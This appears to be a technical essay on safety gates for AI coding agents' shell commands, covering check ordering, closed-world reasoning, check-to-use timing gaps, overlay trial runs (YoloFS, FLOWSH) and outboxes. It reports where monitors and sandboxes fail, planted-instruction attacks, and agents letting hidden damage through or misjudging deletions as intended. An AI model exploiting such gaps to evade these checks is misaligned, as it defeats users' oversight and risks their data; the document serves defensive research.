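Take the earlier backup example, just before the database reset runs. Production data is lost if the reset reaches production and the backup is either incomplete or from the wrong database. With the same probabilities as before (0.5%, 2% and 1%), and assuming that the three problems are independent, the scores are:

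| Check | Answer that settles the verdict | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the reset reach production? | No | 99.5% |
| Is the backup complete? | Neither | 0% |
| Is the backup from the right database? | Neither | 0% |

The gate should read the address first, because that check alone is nearly always enough. It needs 1.01 checks on average in this order, and would need 2.01 if it started with the backup. A bad backup does no harm if the reset only reaches a test database, so the gate would still have to read the address.

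The score rates each check on its own, so it can miss checks that help only in combination. If the gate can't read the address, both remaining checks score zero, yet together they rule out harm in 97% of cases. When no single check helps, the gate should score pairs. It should also account for the time and resources each check needs. Reading an address takes milliseconds, but testing a backup properly means restoring it into an empty database.

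Looking can itself do harm. A database address often contains a password, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that an agent can't unread a secret. The gate can avoid this by reading the address itself and giving the agent only the answer, such as "this is production". Querying a remote service is riskier. Kim and colleagues treat even a request to fetch a web page as an effect, because the server can store whatever the URL contains.

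### Waiting until the values exist

Some facts don't exist yet when the agent proposes a command. In `./prepare && mv a.txt out`, the gate can't look up what `out` will be after `./prepare` has run. It would have to check `out` between the two steps.

PaSh-JIT shows that a tool can do this with ordinary shell scripts. Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues built it to speed up scripts by running parts of them in parallel, and describe it in *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization* (2022). The team included all three designers of Jash, the earlier proposal to analyse each command as it arrives.

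One of their examples downloads an archive of books, unpacks it and counts the four-letter words in each book. The script loops over `$(ls "$IN")`, but the folder `$IN` is empty until the download finishes, so nobody can list the loop's files in advance. A sound tool that had to analyse the whole script beforehand would give up on the loop. PaSh-JIT handles it in four steps:

1. Before the script starts, PaSh-JIT finds the commands and pipelines that might be worth speeding up and replaces each with a call to its analyser.
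2. The user's normal shell runs the modified script.
3. At each call, PaSh-JIT saves the shell's state and analyses the next fragment, using the current variables and files.
4. It restores the state and runs a parallel version of the fragment if it could produce one. Otherwise, it runs the original.

PaSh-JIT ran scripts up to 33.7 times faster than the bash shell on a machine with 64 cores. Its compatibility with bash is more relevant to a command gate. It matched bash on 406 of 408 tests of standard shell behaviour, so it can evidently interrupt a script at many points without changing what the script does.

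A gate could insert its checks in the same way. This would help with the long lines that agents write, since most of Claude's shell commands start several programs without a pause. But if its analysis failed, the gate couldn't just run the original fragment, as Kallas and colleagues' system does. Their system only loses some speed that way, while a gate might run the fragment that deletes the database.

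If the gate blocks the fourth program in a line, the first three have already run, which may leave an installation half-finished. A person who approves or rejects the whole line at the start avoids this problem but has less information.

### When "not seen" means "not there"

Many "harmless" verdicts depend on something being absent, such as links out of a folder or other users of a database. The gate therefore needs a rule for deciding when a search was thorough enough to show that something isn't there.

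*Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) addresses this problem for the Unix softbot, the software robot described earlier. Older planning programs assumed that any fact missing from their records was false (the closed-world assumption). This is unsafe on a real computer, where most files are missing from the records. Treating every missing fact as unknown is safe, but then the softbot can't finish a task like "make every file in `/tex` read-only", because there might be a file missing from its records.

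Their solution was to record where the softbot's knowledge is complete. The command `ls -a /tex` lists every file in `/tex`. Suppose it returns `paper.tex` and `proofs.tex`. The softbot records both files, along with a note that it has the full list for this folder. When it later needs to know whether a statement is true, it goes through three steps:

1. If the statement is in its records, it uses the recorded answer, true or false.
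2. If the statement isn't there but falls within an area marked complete, the answer is false.
3. Otherwise, the answer is unknown.

So `notes.tex` is definitely not in `/tex`, but may or may not be in `/home`. *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni, Golden and Weld, 1997) formally defines this "local closed-world" knowledge. An agent has it for a type of statement if it knows whether each statement of that type is true or false.

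Actions can create or destroy such knowledge. Suppose the softbot has a complete list of the files in `/tex` and their lengths:

| Action | Is the list of files and lengths still complete? |
| --- | --- |
| Move a file out of `/tex` | Yes |
| Move in a file of unknown length | No, until the softbot checks that file |
| Compress a file in `/tex` | No, because its length has changed |
| Delete everything in `/tex` | Yes, even if the list was incomplete before |

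This bookkeeping avoided much repeated looking. On one set of 22 file-handling problems, the softbot executed 724 steps without it and 55 with it, and total computing time fell from 966 seconds to 109. A gate could likewise search a project completely for links once, then check the next several commands without searching again, unless one of them might have created a link.

The difficulty for a gate is deciding which observations are complete:

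| Observation | When "not listed" means "not there" |
| --- | --- |
| `ls -a` on a readable folder | For every file directly in that folder |
| Plain `ls` | Only for names that don't start with a dot |
| `find` with "permission denied" errors | Only in folders it could open |
| The first page of a cloud service's list | Only if there are no more pages |
| A Terraform plan | Only for resources Terraform manages |

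An analyser could store this in each command's specification. For example, the specification of `find` would include the rule that an empty result shows there are no matches only if `find` reported no errors.

Golden and colleagues also assume that nothing else changes the machine without the softbot's knowledge, which they admit is a simplification. The real softbot gave its beliefs expiry times and tried to recover when a belief turned out to be wrong.

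### The gap between looking and acting

Suppose an agent is about to run `rm -rf latest/*`. The gate checks `latest`, which is a link to `/work/run/41`, an old test run, and approves the command. Before the command starts, a scheduled job points `latest` at run 42, which somebody is still using, so the command deletes run 42 instead. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

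Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it for agents that use web browsers. Let a be the action, s₁ the state when the agent checked, and s₂ the state when the action takes effect. Let Bind(a, s) be the thing that a refers to in state s. There is a problem if

Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂)

In one example, an agent plans to click on a news page, but an advertisement loads over the target while the agent is still thinking, so the same click opens the advertisement. The researchers found such problems widespread across ten open-source browser agents.

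Checking the page again just before the action can cut the gap between check and action from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) instead combine the checking tool and the acting tool into one call. The agent then doesn't have to think between them, so the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

How much this helps depends on how often the fact changes. Suppose the scheduled job moves `latest` once an hour on average, at random times. The chance that it does so during a gap of t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/3600):

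| Gap | Chance that the link moves |
| --- | --- |
| 0.07 seconds | 0.002% |
| 1.7 seconds | 0.05% |
| 10 minutes, while a person decides | 15% |

A gate that asks a person should therefore repeat its checks after the person answers. An attacker who can watch for the right moment is much harder to stop, because a program can exploit a gap of 0.07 seconds.

Operating systems offer two better remedies. One is to stop using a name that can change its meaning. The gate could replace `latest/*` with `/work/run/41/*`, so that moving the link no longer matters. (Another process could still replace the folder `/work/run/41` itself. A program can avoid even this by opening the folder once and working through that open connection.)

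The other remedy is to combine the check and the action in a single operation. For example, the command `git push --force-with-lease=main:4f2a91c` overwrites the branch `main` on a server only if the branch still points to the commit `4f2a91c`. If a colleague has pushed new commits in the meantime, the command fails and leaves them intact. The small sandboxes that Adam and colleagues put around file operations follow the same principle by checking the real path just as the tool is about to write to it.

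There is little evidence on how often this gap matters for agents. Lilienthal and Hong judged 56 of 66 office and banking tasks potentially vulnerable, but their automatic detector found at most a quarter of those. Their three defences together reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five if each task ran once. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, lists only two papers on the problem, and neither tests shell commands.

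### Running the command in a copy

Looking first works only if the gate can identify which fact to check, and it can't do that for an unfamiliar program such as `./tidy`. A trial run avoids this problem because the program runs with the machine's real variables, links and files, so the result reflects whichever of them matter.

Copying the whole disk for every command would be far too slow. Trial-run systems often use an overlay filesystem, which puts an empty layer on top of the real files:

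- When a program reads a file, it gets the version in the top layer if there is one, and the real file otherwise.
- When it changes a file, the filesystem first copies the file to the top layer and changes the copy.
- When it deletes a file, the filesystem adds a marker to the top layer that hides the real file.

After the command finishes, the top layer contains all its file changes. The gate can apply them to the real files or throw them away. If an agent ran `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` with `DIR` empty, the top layer would contain deletion markers, but every real file would still be there.

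In the earlier session of ten commands, a trial run would show what the unknown programs `./prepare` and `./tidy` do to the files, including whether `./tidy` deletes the user's photos.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tests how well an agent uses this information. The researchers built 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as a code formatter, also does hidden damage. Without YoloFS, the researchers' filesystem, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage in the list of file changes and undid it in eight projects, without being told to look for it.

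In the other three, the agent decided that the damage was intended. In one, a script copied a project's source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. Claude noticed the deletion but took it to be a normal part of deployment. YoloFS still held the changes back for the user to review, since an agent can't commit its own changes. But a trial run doesn't supply a harm condition, so a checker with a complete record of what happened can still misjudge whether the user wanted it.

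Ordinary overlays are awkward for long sessions. A single top layer mixes the changes from all commands, so users can't undo just one command. Giving each command its own layer slows down file access, and in the paper's tests the standard Linux overlay failed at about 50 layers. YoloFS instead keeps a log of changes separate from the current view of the files. It barely slowed normal file access and took 3.5 extra seconds to apply changes to more than 100,000 files at the end.

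### How FLOWSH decides what to let through

FLOWSH uses the standard overlay but applies or discards the changes after each command. It is mainly a defence against planted instructions, so it tracks where information comes from and where it goes. Each piece of data has a label that records whether its source is trusted and who may read it.

A command starts with the label of the agent's conversation so far. It then picks up the label of every file it opens and every server it contacts:

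command's label = conversation ⊔ files opened ⊔ servers contacted

The symbol ⊔ means that the result keeps the restrictions of every source. If a command draws on one untrusted source, it counts as untrusted. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Cleo may read another, only Ben may read anything made from both.

FLOWSH runs the command in a sandbox and handles its reads, writes and requests in different ways:

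- **Reads:** a monitor in the Linux kernel records every file the command opens. If it misses a record, FLOWSH assumes that the command may have read any file.
- **File changes:** these stay in the overlay until the command ends. If the policy allows all of them, FLOWSH applies them. Otherwise, it asks the user to accept or reject the whole set, because applying only half could leave the files inconsistent.
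- **Network requests:** all traffic goes through a proxy, a program that sits between the command and the internet. The proxy checks each request before sending it. If the policy forbids a request, the proxy doesn't send it, and the agent can ask for approval to try again.

In the earlier example of the planted instruction, FLOWSH holds back the changes that installing `acme-compare` would make to the protected directory and prompts the user. If the program tries to send the design document to the attacker, the proxy blocks the transfer.

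Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH on 17 office and research tasks, which they call knowledge tasks, and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line work. They ran each task three times with GPT-6.2 Sol. An ideal approver answered every request correctly:

| | Knowledge tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
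| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Approval for every shell command | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals than the lax sandbox on knowledge tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. Its task completion rate was also lower, by 7.9 percentage points on knowledge tasks and 9.7 on Terminal-Bench.

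The drop in approvals is large, but the lax sandbox is a weak baseline. It allows everything, so in this test it had to request approval for every action whose safety it couldn't guarantee. The comparison doesn't include a language-model judge like the one in auto mode, which seldom interrupts the user. The 7.9-point gap is only four runs out of 51. On Terminal-Bench, the gap was 26 runs, and 21 of FLOWSH's failures involved tasks that needed a program to keep running in the background. FLOWSH stops these programs when a command ends, so better engineering might recover much of the loss.

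In 39 of 45 attacks, the user's first approval request would have been for the attack itself. If people spot harm better early in a session, as Anthropic's testers did, seeing that request first could help more than the lower total number of requests, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this with real people. With nobody to approve requests, FLOWSH blocked all 40 attacks that reached the model but completed only 58.8% of the knowledge tasks.

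It also slows down each shell call, which took 0.4 to 1.0 seconds, compared with less than 0.1 in the lax sandbox. Whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer.

The policy in these tests would help much less against honest mistakes. It lets a command change files outside the task's folder as long as everything the command and the agent have read is trusted. If an agent working only with the user's own trusted files ran `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` with `DIR` empty, the information-flow rules would allow the deletions, and FLOWSH would apply them unless a separate sandbox rule protected those paths. The overlay would list the deleted files, but the policy has no rule that checks this list. Adding a rule such as "ask if more than 20 existing files disappear" seems easy and would make FLOWSH far more useful against accidents.

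### Can anyone predict what a shell command will do?

Kim and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict the effects of shell commands. The evidence supports this objection for local programs without a specification. In three of the YoloFS projects, the damage came from a compiled program whose source code wasn't available. An analyser would have had to return "undecided" for all three, while the trial runs showed which files had changed. The objection is weaker for familiar commands such as `rm`, which have specifications.

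No overlay can take back a request once a server has received it. FLOWSH therefore has to judge each request before sending it, just as a simulation would. It considers only the command's label and the server's address, not what the request asks for, so it cannot distinguish a request to list a hosting provider's storage volumes from a request to delete one if both go to the same address. In the PocketOS deletion, the harmful request went to the company's own hosting provider, an address that a sensible policy would probably allow. Kim and colleagues suggest that a future version could consider what each credential permits.

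If FLOWSH blocks a request, the rest of the command may behave differently, since a program that can't reach its server often stops with an error. A trial run can't test some local actions either. FLOWSH hides the connection that programs use to control Docker, which runs containers, so a trial run of a command that deletes a Docker volume would fail. For a remote deletion, the gate needs a specification of what the request does or a preview from the service.

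Delay is a partial solution for some outgoing actions. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds messages and other outward-facing actions in an "outbox" while the agent works. At the end of the task, the system checks the file changes and the waiting actions together, then releases or cancels them. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a password, summarises it and prepares a message for a team chat. Each step looks reasonable, but the check at the end can trace the message back to the password.

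An outbox works well for a chat message because the agent rarely needs the reply. It would work badly for a request to create a server, because the agent needs the new server's address for its next step. After an action is released, Cordon can only record the action or try to compensate for it, for example by sending a correction.

The three approaches compare as follows:

| | Read-only check | Trial run | Simulation |
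| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time per command | Usually well under a second on a local disk | 0.4 to 1.0 seconds with FLOWSH | At most 0.12 seconds for SaSh on short agent commands |
| Preparation | Knowing which fact matters | A sandbox and a harm condition | Command specifications and a harm condition |
| Unfamiliar local program | Little help | Shows its file changes | "Undecided" |
| Remote deletion | Can identify the target | Can only send or block the request | Predicts it if a specification exists |
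| What a clean result means | The fact was true when the gate looked | This run did no harm that the gate could observe | No state considered possible leads to harm |
| Typical failure | The fact changes before the command runs | The program does its damage later or outside the copy | A specification leaves out an effect |

A trial run has a timing advantage over both alternatives because the gate approves changes that have already happened in the copy, so it doesn't matter if the program would behave differently the next time. But the real files can change before the changes are approved. If the user edits `report.txt` during that time, applying the agent's version could overwrite the edit, so the gate should first check that the real file still matches the version the command started from.
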